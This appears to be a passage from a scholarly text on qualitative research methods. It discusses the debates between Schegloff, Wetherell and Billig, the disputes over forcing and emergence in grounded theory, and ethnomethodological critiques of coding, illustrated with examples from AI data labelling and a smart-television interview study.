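Wetherell disagrees with Schegloff about what it takes to explain why someone says a particular thing at a particular point. In the conversation she analyses, a boy named Paul suggests that another boy, Aaron, had been "out on the pull", meaning looking for sex. Aaron eventually answers that the young women wanted something casual too. A conversation analyst can show that this is a defence against an accusation. Wetherell also wants to know why these boys treat it as a good defence, and why being "on the pull" needs defending at all when they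 can also call four partners in one weekend "good".

Wetherell answers that the boys draw on *interpretative repertoires*, familiar lines of argument that a speaker can evoke with a phrase. In one, sex is a male achievement; in another, drink is an excuse; in a third, sex needs a relationship or at least some reciprocity. Nobody spells these out, but the boys' remarks would make little sense without them. Wetherell would also look at what the boys leave out. For instance, they mention that women might have desires of their own only once Aaron needs this for his defence.

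She also points out that the analyst picks the extract. If only a few seconds of talk count as evidence, the analyst makes the boys' earlier conversations irrelevant by leaving them out, whatever the boys think. So Schegloff imposes his own concerns too, and she accuses him of an "act of colonization" for trying to hold the whole field to his narrow idea of relevance. She says his advice is also impractical, because a study like hers may contain thousands of interruptions and nobody could analyse each of them first.

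In *Reply to Wetherell* (1998), Schegloff responds that "why that now?" is a question for the participants before it is one for the analyst. People constantly ask it about each other's words, gestures and tone of voice, and their reactions show what they concluded. He likes Wetherell's questions about Aaron's defence because the boys themselves treat Paul's remark as needing an answer, and he thinks conversation analysis is the right way to pursue those questions.

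But he thinks she has overlooked the interviewer. Nigel is an adult researcher who brought up the subject and then asked "Is that good?" The boys may have produced a defence for him that they would never have bothered with among themselves.

This is a good point, although Schegloff overstates it when he says that Nigel hardly appears in Wetherell's analysis. She does describe how Nigel's questions make it harder for Aaron to keep presenting the weekend as an achievement. But she doesn't ask what the boys think the interview is for, so she can't tell whether the objection to being "on the pull" comes from their common room or from the interview.

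Schegloff has less to say about the repertoires. To hear "they wanted it too" as a defence, an analyst must already know that casual sex looks worse when one person was hoping for more. Nearly any adult would know this, and a conversation analyst would rely on it without comment. Wetherell wants to state it openly and ask where it came from. Schegloff's argument doesn't rule out stating it, and where it came from is a historical question that no recording of three boys could answer. He accepts that such work can follow the analysis of the talk but says it would no longer be conversation analysis, so the disagreement at that point is partly about what to call it.

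### Billig's objection

Billig (1999), in *Whose terms?*, turned the charge of imperialism back on Schegloff. He argued that conversation analysts claim to study people in their own terms but write about "adjacency pairs" (pairs of turns such as a question and its answer) and "preference structures", when Marsha and Tony, whose conversation Schegloff had analysed, were talking about a car. Schegloff replied that people use adjacency pairs when they talk, even though they don't talk about them.

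That reply is convincing, because people can use something without having a word for it, as children use verbs for years before they hear the word "verb". But it changes the charge. If analysts may use words that the participants never used, then the problem with "male power" must be that nobody has shown Marsha and Tony acting on it, not that they never used the phrase. A critical analyst could try to show that they did act on it.

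The same goes for grounded theory. Neither Xavier nor Frank, the two developers in the worked example of coding, would have described himself as "working from the name". The test is whether they were doing it, and the researcher can look for evidence of that.

Billig's other main objection is that conversation analysis assumes equality. Its practitioners write about "participants" and "members", and often call them by their first names, as if every conversation were a friendly chat. Billig quotes the conversation analyst Paul Drew, who wrote that people in ordinary conversation generally have equal rights to speak, at least in principle, unlike people in courtrooms and classrooms. Feminists have long argued that private life is less equal than this.

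The names can also hide the speakers' caretaking roles. Joey lives with Tony, which makes the couple an unusual basis for conclusions about gender. Readers would have noticed that immediately if Schegloff had labelled the speakers "primary caretaker" and "secondary caretaker".

Billig then asks readers to imagine a recording of a rape. It would be grotesque to call the attacker and the victim "co-participants", and an analyst who studied how they took turns to speak would have missed the point.

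On the question of equality, Schegloff relies on the turn-taking rules he had described in a 1974 paper with Sacks and Gail Jefferson. According to that paper, these rules allow any distribution of turns, from equal to very lopsided, and if anything they tend to concentrate the talk in two people. Conversation doesn't assign turns in advance the way a court does, so if one person dominates, an analyst can go to each point where someone else might have spoken and see how it happened. This should be useful to anyone who wants to study oppression.

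He also rejects the idea that turn-taking is irrelevant where there is violence. He had spent several weeks with a seminar examining recordings of families at risk, trying to understand how an ordinary conversation sometimes ends in a man attacking a woman. His other example is a student who was getting obscene phone calls. She started picking up the phone without speaking, and the caller never spoke either, because the person who answers is supposed to speak first. Even a man making obscene calls followed this rule, and she could use that to protect herself.

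Schegloff is persuasive about turn-taking, but Drew's remark suggests that some of his colleagues did assume equality. Billig is more persuasive about names. Schegloff prefers first names because people use them with each other, and because a label such as "caretaker" assumes the result of an analysis that nobody has done yet. Billig answers that every way of naming people, including by first name, assumes something, and that this is acceptable as long as analysts admit it. Schegloff comes close to agreeing when he says that any naming practice is open to complaint. He also grants that responsibility for the car may be an issue in the call, since Marsha stresses that the damage happened "right out in front of my house". But he wants analysts to show this from the talk rather than build it into the labels.

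In their last exchange, Schegloff and Billig argue about who decides what is relevant. Schegloff thinks that if academic communities decide, each will retreat into its own point of view and there will be no way to choose between them. He thinks the people in the conversation give the analyst a single standard. Billig thinks researchers can't avoid bringing their own questions, because someone has to decide, for example, to collect recordings about child care. Schegloff says that conversation analysts often start with a recording and no question, and that some of their best work has begun this way.

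They seem to be talking about different stages of research. A researcher couldn't learn from Marsha and Tony's call whether to study separated parents or surgeons, so Billig is right about choosing a subject. But once the researcher makes a claim about what Marsha was doing, her own conduct is the best evidence, and agreement among scholars who all expected to find male power would be a poor substitute.

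Feminist researchers only partly agreed with Billig and Wetherell. In *Making gender relevant*, Stokoe and Smithson (2001) judged conversation analysis useful for studying gender but also found problems in it that its practitioners had not examined. In a paper on workplaces, Stokoe argues that researchers who start with gender as a given category, and then measure differences or ask people about them, exaggerate its importance and can create stereotypes. She recommends studying recordings to see whether, when and how gender comes to matter.

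### A meeting about data labels

The same dispute arises over AI work, where researchers often have good reason to think that pay and insecure contracts matter even if nobody mentions them. In an imaginary case, a chatbot company hires a labelling firm whose workers read conversations and mark them as harmful or harmless. The firm employs them on monthly contracts and pays them a fixed amount per conversation.

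In a video meeting, Dana, an engineer from the chatbot company, proposes that the labellers read each conversation from the beginning, not just the last message. For two seconds nobody speaks. Then Ravi, one of the labellers, asks, "For every one?" Dana says she means only the unclear ones, and Ravi says that's fine. Nobody mentions money or contracts during the meeting.

A critical analyst might say that Ravi was protesting about unpaid work but disguised the protest as a question about procedure because he was not in a position to refuse. A conversation analyst would say less. Ravi's question singles out the number of conversations, Dana treats it as an objection by reducing the number, and Ravi accepts the reduction. The amount of reading was evidently a problem for Ravi, and Dana understood this. Schegloff had the same kind of evidence for the weakness of Marsha's "yeh".

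None of it shows that the problem was pay. A labeller on an hourly wage might ask the same question if he found the conversations upsetting or thought the extra reading was pointless. The critical analyst has gone beyond the evidence, and would probably have found a disguised protest whatever Ravi had said.

But the conversation analyst has missed an important fact about pay. If reading from the beginning takes three times as long and the piece rate stays the same, Dana's original proposal would have cut the labellers' hourly earnings by two thirds. This is true even if nobody at the meeting was thinking about it, and a researcher could establish it by checking the contract and timing the work.

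The researcher could also find out whether pay was behind Ravi's question by asking him afterwards, or by attending earlier meetings, as Wetherell's point about short extracts would suggest. Comparing this firm with one that pays by the hour would be even better. If labellers there readily agree to longer reading, pay is a good explanation for the objection here. Schegloff would call this approach positivistic, because the researcher sorts the meetings by a category that nobody in them mentioned. We would learn little from the comparison about how Ravi and Dana settled the matter so quickly, but we could use it to answer a question about pay that we can't answer from the recording.

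The contracts are harder to study. Suppose another labeller, Mei, thinks the new rule will produce worse labels but says nothing because her contract runs out on Friday. On the recording, her silence sounds the same as agreement, so an analyst following Schegloff's approach can't say anything about her.

Wetherell would reasonably ask why nobody talks about contracts, but people at a meeting leave an unlimited number of things unmentioned. The analyst needs some reason to think that this absence means something. For example, the labellers might complain about their contracts every day in a group chat but never in front of Dana. Keeping quiet about contracts would then be something they do together, and so a participants' orientation in Schegloff's own sense. A researcher could only discover this by spending time with the labellers outside the meeting.

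Experience of the work would help too. A former labeller might immediately hear "For every one?" as a question about money. She could be wrong, since Ravi may not share her old concerns, but she would know what to check.

The charge of imperialism is fair if an analyst who has only the recording says that Ravi was protesting about his pay. An analyst who says that Dana's proposal would have cut Ravi's pay isn't open to the charge, because that claim doesn't depend on what anyone at the meeting was thinking. A code such as "resisting unpaid work" combines the two claims, which is one reason some ethnomethodologists distrust coding altogether.

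## Do some versions of grounded theory force categories on the data?

Grounded theorists accuse one another of something similar, which they call *forcing*: fitting data into categories that the researcher chose before looking. The alternative is *emergence*, in which the researcher finds the categories by comparing incidents. If a sociologist goes to the labelling firm to study resistance and codes every question the labellers ask as an act of resistance, she has forced the category. A category would have emerged if she had gone without that interest, compared thirty meetings and noticed that labellers query a change whenever it adds reading.

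Glaser used this distinction to criticize Strauss, with whom he had founded grounded theory. In 1990, Strauss and Juliet Corbin published a textbook, *Basics of Qualitative Research*. Glaser responded in 1992 with *Emergence vs. Forcing*, in which he accused them of betraying the method. They never replied in public. Ten years later he made the same accusation against Charmaz. Most recent grounded theories of AI work follow her version, so if he is right, many of their categories may have been forced on the data.

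### What each version lets the researcher bring

In Glaser's version, usually called classic grounded theory, researchers start with no precise research question, only an "abstract wonderment" about what is going on and how people handle it. They don't read the literature on the area until their main category is in place, but they do need a good general knowledge of sociological theory. In *Theoretical Sensitivity* (1978), Glaser listed groups of abstract terms for connecting codes to one another, which he called coding families. One family contains causes, conditions and consequences, another degrees and limits, and another norms and values. Researchers pick whichever terms suit the data.

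Strauss and Corbin give every researcher the same scheme, called the coding paradigm. Kelle, in *The Development of Categories*, lists the six things it has researchers look for around each main category: the phenomenon people are dealing with, its causes, its context, other conditions that influence it, what people do about it, and what happens as a result. In a study of chronic pain, for instance, the researcher would look for situations in which patients have to manage pain, then for how they manage it, and then work out who uses which method under which conditions. Strauss and Corbin also let researchers read whatever they like before they start.

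The scheme is easy to apply to Xavier, the developer who spent days on errors in a teammate's code. The phenomenon is the failing code, and the cause is a new release of Keras. The context is a team he has just joined, the other condition is a colleague within earshot, the action is searching forums, and the result is several lost days. This summary is clear, but it makes Xavier look more purposeful than he was. He was trying everything he could think of, which is closer to having no strategy.

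Charmaz calls her version constructivist because she thinks researchers and participants make the data and the categories together. A developer will probably describe a failed project differently to a former engineer than to a sociologist, and the two interviewers will follow up different parts of the story. Charmaz therefore lets researchers bring their interests and earlier knowledge to the analysis, but expects them to examine how these affect it.

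### Glaser's charge

In *Are There Two Methods of Grounded Theory?*, Hernandez objects that Strauss and Corbin require every category to have conditions, actions and consequences, and that they allow researchers to take concepts from the literature and then look for them in the field. She thinks this leads to what the 1967 book called "exampling", where a researcher looks for examples of an idea they already have. The examples can't correct the idea, because the researcher picked them to fit it.

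This is a real danger, but it comes more from how researchers choose their examples than from the scheme. Someone who tries the six headings on every incident, including the awkward ones, can still find that a heading stays empty. Hernandez also criticises the "flip-flop", in which researchers imagine the opposite of what they have found to think of new categories. After reading about Xavier, for example, a researcher might imagine a developer who checks the version within a minute. That does no harm as long as the researcher then looks for such a developer and drops the category if there isn't one.

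Kelle (2005), in *"Emergence" vs. "Forcing" of Empirical Data?*, finds some basis for Glaser's charge but thinks he exaggerates. The coding paradigm does come from the pragmatism of the American philosophers John Dewey and George Herbert Mead, and it directs attention to what people intend and do. But it is close to how anybody would describe purposeful action, and it is compatible with many theories. It works less well for studying something larger than individual actions. For instance, if labelling firms in several countries bid against each other, the rate per conversation may fall without anyone intending it, and a researcher who codes mainly for strategies could easily miss this.

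Seidel and Urquhart (2013), in *On emergence and forcing in information systems grounded theory studies*, pointed out that for two decades nobody had checked whether the paradigm leads to forcing in practice. They examined articles from leading journals in their field that had used the paradigm, and found that researchers applied it deliberately and flexibly. This is evidence against the view that researchers mechanically fill in six boxes, but it doesn't settle whether the paradigm forces categories on the data, because a published article doesn't show which categories the researchers would have found without it.

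Glaser's complaint about Charmaz is different, since she has no scheme to impose. In *Constructivist Grounded Theory?*, Glaser (2002) wrote that she uses constructivism "to legitimate forcing". He argued that a researcher who believes she helps make the data anyway can use that belief to justify making them her way. He accepted that researchers shape interviewees' answers when an interview guide suggests what to say, as Cannavale and colleagues' questions about the traditional steps of requirements work may have done. But he thought most grounded theorists mainly listen, so they rarely have this problem.

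His best example is Amy Calvin's dissertation. Calvin wanted to study the instructions people leave for the end of their lives, particularly about organ donation, but made no progress. When she listened to the participants, she found that people with an irreversible illness were trying to preserve themselves while their bodies failed. This also explained why they weren't offering their organs. If Calvin had kept to her original question, she would probably have listed reasons for not donating without learning what they had in common.

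But Charmaz could accept all of this. Her version doesn't require a researcher to keep an unproductive question, and in her own example, Jane Hood changes direction halfway through her study. The real disagreement is about participants' stated concerns. Glaser thinks that people's main concern is always relevant and that the researcher's professional concern usually isn't. Charmaz had argued in 2000 that what people take for granted may matter much more than what they talk about, so relying on their stated concerns can lead to trivial results. Schegloff and Wetherell had disagreed about much the same thing in 1998.

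Charmaz also holds that unacknowledged assumptions do more harm than stated ones. Every researcher has some, and if nobody mentions them, neither the researcher nor the reader can allow for them. Charmaz (2014) applies this to the 1967 book itself, finding a North American outlook in its emphasis on efficient strategies, successful results, usefulness for policy and personal career advancement.

She is right that stating an assumption helps the reader, but it doesn't correct the analysis. A researcher might state that she supports trade unions and then code Ravi's "For every one?" as resistance. The code may still be wrong, even though she has been honest about where it came from.

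### Carlin and Kim's argument

In 2019, Carlin and Kim connected Glaser's complaint with Schegloff's. They argued that researchers who use the later versions code their data with categories from outside the setting, so the results reflect the researchers' decisions instead of the participants' understanding. They called this theoretical imperialism and thought researchers could avoid it by following the 1967 book in full.

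Carlin and Kim came to the subject through research on children's storytelling, where many researchers use thematic analysis. These researchers code the data, group the codes into themes and report the themes, usually without theoretical sampling or trying to build a theory. Carlin and Kim complain that they treat stories as containers of information about a topic and ignore what people are doing when they tell them. For example, a researcher might code a child's story about a fight as "peer conflict" when the child was mainly telling it to put off going to bed.

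Carlin and Kim then read published papers in information science and dentistry. Some described grounded theory only briefly or relied on second-hand accounts of it. Others mixed up the versions, or ended the analysis once they had a set of categories. Carlin and Kim partly blame Strauss and Corbin's textbook, which is easier to read than the 1967 book and which they consider looser in its treatment of data. They quote another critic's remark that its extra steps encourage students to "look for data rather than look at data". They judge Charmaz's version more harshly, saying it is no longer grounded theory because its users bring theoretical commitments to the data.

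Carlin and Kim also describe a "cumulation problem", meaning that studies pile up without building on each other. The 1967 book treats a library as a kind of field site, where a researcher can compare documents and earlier studies with new incidents. Carlin and Kim think later researchers have forgotten this and use earlier work only to write a literature review. Their complaint is fair, and it would apply to much of the research on AI work. A researcher with a category such as "getting below the name" could look for further incidents in Dolata and Crowston's projects at IBM instead of just citing them.

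The argument against the later versions is weaker, because it rests on a critical reading of published papers. Carlin and Kim did not give the same interviews to researchers using different versions and compare the categories, or ask any dentists or patients whether a category seemed foreign to them. They can therefore show that some researchers use grounded theory badly, but not that the later versions are the reason. Carlin and Kim themselves say that researchers have cited the 1967 book far more often than they have used or understood it, so its readers evidently make mistakes too.

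They do praise some work, including Constance Mellon's 1986 study of "library anxiety", the fear that new students feel in a university library. The concept is useful, and librarians had seen the behaviour for years. But "library anxiety" sounds much more like a researcher's label than a student's, so it is hard to see why they accept it and reject other researchers' labels.

They are also too hard on thematic analysis. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, whose 2006 paper did much to popularise it, present it as a method in its own right, so it isn't just incomplete grounded theory. Researchers can take their themes from a theory or build them up from the data, and only the first resembles forcing. If a company wants to know what its labellers complain about, a careful list of themes may be enough. The method's real limitation, as the children's stories show, is that a theme records what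 somebody talked about but not why they brought it up at that moment.

### Do categories emerge?

Carlin and Kim's remedy depends on the 1967 book telling researchers how to get categories from data without bringing in their own. Kelle doubts that it does. The book advises researchers to ignore the literature on their area so that it won't contaminate the categories. But it also says that nobody approaches reality as a blank slate and that researchers need a perspective to recognise what is relevant. Glaser and Strauss called this ability *theoretical sensitivity* but gave no clear rules for using it without forcing categories on the data.

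Kelle once advised some junior researchers who had taken literally the idea that categories emerge from the data. Worried about imposing structure, they tried to read their interviews without preconceptions and decided that everything was important. They coded every incident, however marginal, wrote many memos and discussed them at length, until they had more material than they could handle. They had avoided forcing categories on the data but had no basis for deciding what mattered.

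Other novices make the opposite mistake and use emergence as an excuse to avoid discussing earlier research. In *What Grounded Theory Is Not*, Suddaby (2006) describes seeing this in some of the manuscripts he reviewed for a management journal. He considers it a misreading of Glaser and Strauss, who thought that studies of a particular area usually help in building a more general theory. In his view, the main danger of knowing the literature is that researchers start testing a hypothesis, perhaps without realising it, when they should be observing.

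As precautions, he suggests that researchers draw on more than one field, keep reminding themselves that what they see depends partly on who they are, or aim to extend an existing theory instead of inventing a new one. Drawing on more than one field is probably the most useful, because it gives the researcher rival explanations to compare.

Thomas and James (2006), in *Reinventing grounded theory*, reject the idea that researchers discover theories. People discover things that already exist, such as the moons of Jupiter, and invent things that could have turned out differently, such as the telephone. Thomas and James think a theory of social life is more like the telephone. They imagine a researcher reading that a teacher shouted "No!" and pushed a child out of the door. The researcher can't help judging whether the teacher behaved reasonably, and that judgment comes from a lifetime of dealing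 with people.

They also cite a criticism of Strauss's demonstration of coding, which used field notes about a nurse in a cardiac recovery unit. Strauss paid close attention to how much independence the nurse had in different tasks, a standard topic in the sociology of work, but he ignored gender, and his codes left out most of the emotion. His codes may all be correct, but they clearly reflect the interests of a sociologist of work.

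Thomas and James also criticize Charmaz. They welcome her emphasis on interpretation but see no reason to keep calling the result grounded theory, and they would rather researchers offered a good narrative without claiming to explain or predict anything. This goes too far, because researchers can make their own categories and still find out that some are better than others. The telephone, in Thomas and James's own comparison, is an invention, but we can still test whether it carries a voice. The category "social loss" could have failed too. If nurses had given the same care whether they considered a patient's death a great loss or a small one, the category would have explained very little.

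### How free is the classic version?

The classic version has no compulsory scheme, but its researchers still bring many theoretical ideas to the data. Kelle points out that where Glaser's coding families draw on sociology, they mostly concern people's actions, goals and strategies, which is the same outlook as Strauss and Corbin's. No family comes from systems theory, for example. Glaser's researchers choose from a longer list, and they do so after seeing some data, which makes it easier to drop a concept that doesn't fit. But much of the theory goes unstated, so readers can't tell which alternatives the researcher considered. With Strauss and Corbin's scheme, readers at least know what the researcher was looking for.

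The founders didn't start from abstract wonderment either. *Continual Permutations of Misunderstanding* (Bryant, 2020) mentions that each had recently lost a parent when they began to study dying. This may well have made them better observers, but it also gave them a personal reason to find some things on the wards important. Glaser later softened his advice, telling researchers to "suspend" their preconceptions rather than forget them. That is more realistic, although researchers can only suspend the preconceptions they know about.

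Glaser's main defence is that constant comparison removes bias, because researchers' personal input soon drops out when they compare many incidents from many people. This should work for a careless code or one participant's eccentric opinion, but not for an assumption that the researcher applies to every incident. Someone who codes a hundred labellers' questions as resistance will still see resistance after comparing them.

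One of Glaser's examples has this problem. Employers require some nurses to go back to school for a higher degree, and Glaser says that the nurses are being "credentialized", whatever they say about it. If he only means that the degree is compulsory, he is right, and anyone can check this in the employer's rules. But if he means that credentializing is the pattern behind the nurses' behaviour, nothing they say could count against his claim, so collecting more of their answers would not protect against error.

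Kelle's more practical test is whether a concept makes the researcher overlook interesting events. A broad concept such as "identity" rules out very little, so it is safe to start with. The hypothesis that middle-class teenagers are more likely to go to university is much more specific, and a researcher who organised open-ended interviews around it would ignore most of what people said. Kelle adds that the data must give a reason for using a concept. In a study of people who look after elderly relatives, a researcher should code for costs and benefits only if the carers mention something that could count as a cost or benefit.

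Broad concepts have a drawback, because a concept that fits everything can't turn out to be wrong. The workshop participant who labelled nearly every line "stress" had this problem. Kelle therefore wants researchers to make their concepts more specific as they learn about the setting. This is good advice for users of all three versions, and they can follow it without believing that categories emerge by themselves.

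Forcing is also a different fault from theoretical imperialism, although Carlin and Kim treat them as one. Forcing concerns how a category got into the analysis, while Schegloff's objection depends on whether the participants were acting on it. A category can emerge from careful comparison and still be foreign to the people it describes, and Glaser accepts that participants may be unaware of the pattern the researcher has named. A borrowed category can also fit. Kelle's example is "emotional labour", which the sociologist Arlie Hochschild developed to describe how flight attendants deal with passengers. A researcher might bring the concept to a study of carers and find that they do work at controlling their feelings in front of the person they look after.

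## Is coding itself an imposition, and what could replace it?

Some ethnomethodologists would object to "emotional labour" even if it fitted every carer in the study. They would also object to "social loss", although that category emerged from the nurses' own remarks. In both cases a researcher has replaced what people said on particular occasions with a general concept. Garfinkel and Sacks (1969), in *On formal structures of practical actions*, called social science that works this way *constructive analysis*.

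### What coding leaves out

Sociologists use indexical expressions as much as anyone else. As an example, Garfinkel and Sacks cite the claim that the objective reality of social facts is sociology's fundamental principle. Depending on when someone says it, other sociologists may hear it as a definition of their work, a goal, a boast or a sales pitch.

Expressions such as "the model is broken" are hard to count or compare, so researchers replace them with ideal ones, study how the ideal ones are structured, and attribute what they find to the actual expressions. Suppose a researcher codes that remark as "locating the fault". After fifty meetings, she finds that "locating the fault" usually comes before "assigning responsibility". She then applies this pattern among her codes to the engineer who made the remark, and reports that the engineer was taking a first step towards blaming someone.

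Garfinkel and Sacks apply the term to much more than coding, including model-building, laboratory experiments and statistics. They think all of these are attempts to repair ordinary talk, and they would rather study how people manage without the repair.

In a passage that Crabtree quotes, the sociologist Michael Lynch, who worked with Garfinkel, says that coding "misses the phenomenon" even when it is accurate. "Locating the fault" may be a correct code for the engineers' exchange, but it leaves out how the question "Broken, or the eval again?" got the first engineer to be more specific. Comparing more incidents would improve the code without recovering that detail. On this view, even the most careful grounded theory fails, because the researcher is trying to move from what people said to something more abstract.

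Rawls traces this interest in single occasions to Garfinkel's argument that the order must already be there in the single case, because people have to recognise what a colleague is doing the one time she does it.

In *Whose tent are we in?*, Lynch gives an example from conversation analysis itself. John Heritage and Chase Raymond collected 102 apologies from recorded telephone calls to test the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea that people apologise more elaborately for worse offences. They sorted the apologies by form, starting with a bare "sorry", and the offences by whether they arose in the immediate exchange or earlier. They found the correlation they expected, except where an apology ran over many turns. But Lynch doubts that Les is apologising in one of their examples, where Mum asks him whether the family are off, Les says "Sorry?", and Mum asks again in slightly different words.

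He is probably right about Les, but this looks like an ordinary coding mistake that Heritage and Raymond could fix by dropping such cases. His deeper objection would still apply to a correct code such as "asking for a repeat". That code would leave out how Mum knew from one word that she should ask again, and why she changed "the family" to "your family" when she did.

Whether this matters depends on the research question. Somebody who wants to know if people apologise more for worse offences can ignore Mum's change of wording. Glaser and Strauss wanted to know why some dying patients got more care than others, and they could not have learned that from a description of how one nurse said "He was so young". Coding misses how people make themselves understood, as Lynch says, but other things are worth studying too.

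### A method for interviews without constructive analysis

Interviews are difficult for ethnomethodologists because a researcher with fifty transcripts has to reduce them somehow. Crabtree thinks researchers can do this with skills they already have.

He uses what Garfinkel, following the sociologist Karl Mannheim, called the *documentary method of interpretation*. People treat something they see or hear as evidence of an underlying pattern, then use the pattern to interpret whatever comes next. If a programmer leaves early twice in one week, her teammates may suspect trouble at home and then hear her short answers at lunch as further evidence of it. Crabtree calls this a members' method because everyone uses it.

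He combines it with Sacks's *hearer's maxim*. If two categories can belong to the same collection, people hear them as belonging to it. Sacks's example was the opening of a child's story, "The baby cried. The mommy picked it up." Nearly everyone takes the mommy to be the baby's own. Crabtree extends the maxim from categories to remarks, so an analyst who can hear two remarks as about the same topic should treat them that way.

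Sacks also noticed that people seldom talk about one topic in a solid block. They make remarks that relate to it, and they can use one of those remarks to jump to something else, so an interviewer can't be sure that people will talk about the topic she had in mind. Crabtree calls a collection of related remarks an *endogenous topic*, because the topic comes from the talk and not from the analyst's theory.

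He sums up the work in six steps:

1. Open a document and use the interview questions, or groups of questions, as headings.
2. Cut extracts from the transcripts, paste them under the headings and highlight what is interesting about each one.
3. While reading on, look for remarks that add to a topic already on the list or introduce a new one.
4. Collect the remarks that go together and give the collection a working title.
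5. Follow topics that don't fit any of the questions, and give them headings of their own.
6. In doubtful cases, apply the hearer's maxim by asking whether these remarks are about the same sort of thing as those.

He tells analysts to keep each question with its answer and not to cut out single words or sentences, since a remark can easily lose its sense out of context. He also warns that nobody can follow the steps mechanically, and urges readers to download his transcripts and try the method themselves.

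### Fifty viewers and a caravan

The transcripts come from a study of television that an AI system adapts to the viewer, using information from smart devices in the home. The researchers built a version of it in a caravan, which they parked near cafés at a centre of television production in Salford and at a digital festival in Bath. Thirty people tried it in Salford and twenty in Bath. Each spent about 20 minutes in the caravan, then about 15 in an interview. The recordings came to 178 pages of transcript, or 67,000 words.

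The interviewers asked people what they thought of the experience, how they would feel about having such technology at home, and how much control they would want over it. People mostly agreed about the experience. They found the caravan "unnerving" or "weird", and one disliked the idea of discussing a programme with someone who had seen a different version.

The most interesting topic came from people who didn't quite answer the question. The interviewers meant the question about AI in the home to be about the future, but some people talked about their lives now. One man sighed and said that he bought new devices, felt a bit fearful for a while and then forgot about it. Someone else disliked having a microphone in the house but said that a phone could listen in too, so "it's either all or nothing I guess".

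Crabtree therefore started looking for remarks about living with smart technology in the present, and he found them in answers to different questions. When an interviewer asked about giving AI access to personal devices, one participant said, "It already has it." Asked about controlling their devices, another called them "leaky". On sharing data with other companies, a third said people had given up the fight, and a fourth said, "We're cyborgs already." Crabtree eventually called this topic "the future is already here".

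He would probably have missed the pattern if he had filed each answer only under its question. The remark about access to devices, for example, would have looked like a vague answer about consent. Together, the remarks suggest that some people judge a new AI product against the devices that already collect their data. A company that asked only whether people would accept more data collection could easily mistake their resignation for approval.

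### Does it avoid imposing categories?

Crabtree accepts that his labels are codes. He says they describe what is in the talk, while a grounded theorist's categories are more abstract. This is fair for a label such as "don't want it", which is close to what people said. But Charmaz's in vivo codes and much of her initial coding also stay close to what people said. The main difference is that Crabtree does not then try to build a theory of what leads people to accept or reject smart television.

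"The future is already here" goes further beyond the talk. Crabtree writes that people see themselves as practically cyborgs, live under a new social covenant and have given up the fight. He joins these ideas into a single line of reasoning, but in the extracts he prints, they come from three people with different attitudes. The one who mentions cyborgs says how much he relies on technology's benefits. The one who mentions a covenant isn't very worried. The one who says that people have given up adds that they still care but can do nothing.

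When someone asked what justified combining answers from people who had never spoken to each other, he replied that they were all responding to the interviewer. That is a good reason for grouping answers to the same question, but it is less convincing for "the future is already here", which he noticed because people were not treating the question as the interviewers had intended. In the telephone call that Schegloff analysed, Marsha's next words showed how she had understood Tony, whereas the visitors to the caravan had no chance to tell each other that they meant different things.

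The interviewers also partly prompted the topic. They had asked about data, devices and control, and one of them told a participant that the AI "was doing things with your data". The participants themselves added that this was already happening to them.

A more serious problem is that people can find patterns where there are none. In an exercise Garfinkel published in 1967, students asked a supposed counsellor yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. Garfinkel had chosen the answers at random, yet the students generally heard them as sensible advice and worked out what the counsellor must have had in mind. They were using the documentary method. Lynch points out that Garfinkel was not recommending this method as a scholarly procedure, and that the exercise showed how flexibly people can use it to put patterns together.

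Crabtree has a stronger case than the students, since the people he interviewed did mean something by their answers. But their remarks seeming to fit together is weak evidence that they belong together. It would help to give several other people the extracts without headings and see whether they made similar groups. This would be a fair test of his method because, although he has no interest in measuring agreement between coders, he says that competent speakers should be able to see his topics in the data.

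He has a good reply to anyone who thinks conventional coding avoids this problem. A coder also uses the documentary method to decide whether a particular remark is a case of a general category. Garfinkel had found something similar among people coding a clinic's files, who relied on ad hoc decisions that their instructions didn't cover. So constructive analysts depend on common sense too, usually without admitting it. Crabtree's method is no worse than theirs in that respect, but he could still find a pattern that isn't there.

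### The transcripts he left out

Crabtree spent several weeks on the analysis and didn't work through all the transcripts. He expects more topics in the rest. When someone objected that this let him choose what suited him, he answered that every analysis is selective and that description is never complete. He also pointed out that the transcripts are public, so anyone can check his interpretation.

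Public data are a safeguard here because a sceptic could read the 67,000 words in about a day, but someone still has to do the checking. Most interview studies can't publish their transcripts so freely because, for example, a labeller who criticises her employer may be easy to identify even without her name.

His other defence is what he calls practical adequacy, meaning that an analysis has gone far enough when it answers the research question. Here the question was whether people would accept the new kind of television. He had found that they wanted, among other things, controls, clearer information about how the system used their data, and human oversight they could trust. He thinks further topics would not undermine these requirements.

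Practical adequacy is a reasonable rule for finding out what designers need to consider, but a poor one for describing what the fifty people thought as a group. If several people refuse to have the system at home unless they can control it, designers have a reason to provide controls, whatever the other transcripts contain. But he also says that people's reactions to the caravan were quite negative. The remaining interviews could change that picture, and a reader can't tell how much without knowing what is in them.

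### Talk that only practitioners can follow

Crabtree's method depends on understanding what people say, and he accepts that this isn't always possible. Many people know how to catch a train, but few know how railway staff coordinate trains, and an interview doesn't give an analyst the experience needed to understand what the staff say. He adds that translated interviews may be just as hard to understand for an analyst who doesn't speak the original language.

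Suppose an engineer says, "The loss went to NaN after warm-up, so we just halved the learning rate." The loss measures a model's errors, and NaN ("not a number") means the calculation has failed. Someone who doesn't know these terms can still tell that something went wrong and that the team changed a setting. But only someone with experience of training models can judge whether "just" refers to a routine fix or to a guess by people who had run out of ideas. An analyst without that experience could code the remark as "problems with training" and miss that the engineer was admitting to a shortcut.

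Crabtree thinks outsiders can often follow more than one would expect. His example is a 1981 paper in which Garfinkel, Lynch and Eric Livingston studied a tape of astronomers discovering a pulsar, a spinning star that sends out beams of radiation. The three had no training in astronomy, but they could describe how the discovery took shape in the astronomers' talk over the evening. This shows that outsiders can follow experts who are working something out together. It is weaker evidence that they can follow experts in interviews, where the expert is talking to the outsider, may simplify, and has no colleague present to object.

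Ethnomethodologists have a requirement, called unique adequacy, for studying talk that outsiders can't follow. Rooke and Seymour (2005) distinguish two versions of it in *Studies of Work*. The weak version requires researchers to know whatever a competent person in the setting would ordinarily know. Saha partly met this requirement by doing some of the data scientists' technical work himself. The strong version requires researchers to describe the setting using only the methods that people there use to organise it, so bringing in a coding scheme breaks the rule.

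Readers can't easily check the weak version, because they can't be certain a researcher has the necessary competence unless they have it too. A sociologist reading about a machine-learning team usually has to judge whether the account is consistent and whether the author seems reliable. Rooke and Seymour suggest that researchers can test their understanding by acting on it in the setting. For instance, a researcher who thinks halving the learning rate is routine could suggest it the next time a run fails and see how the engineers react.

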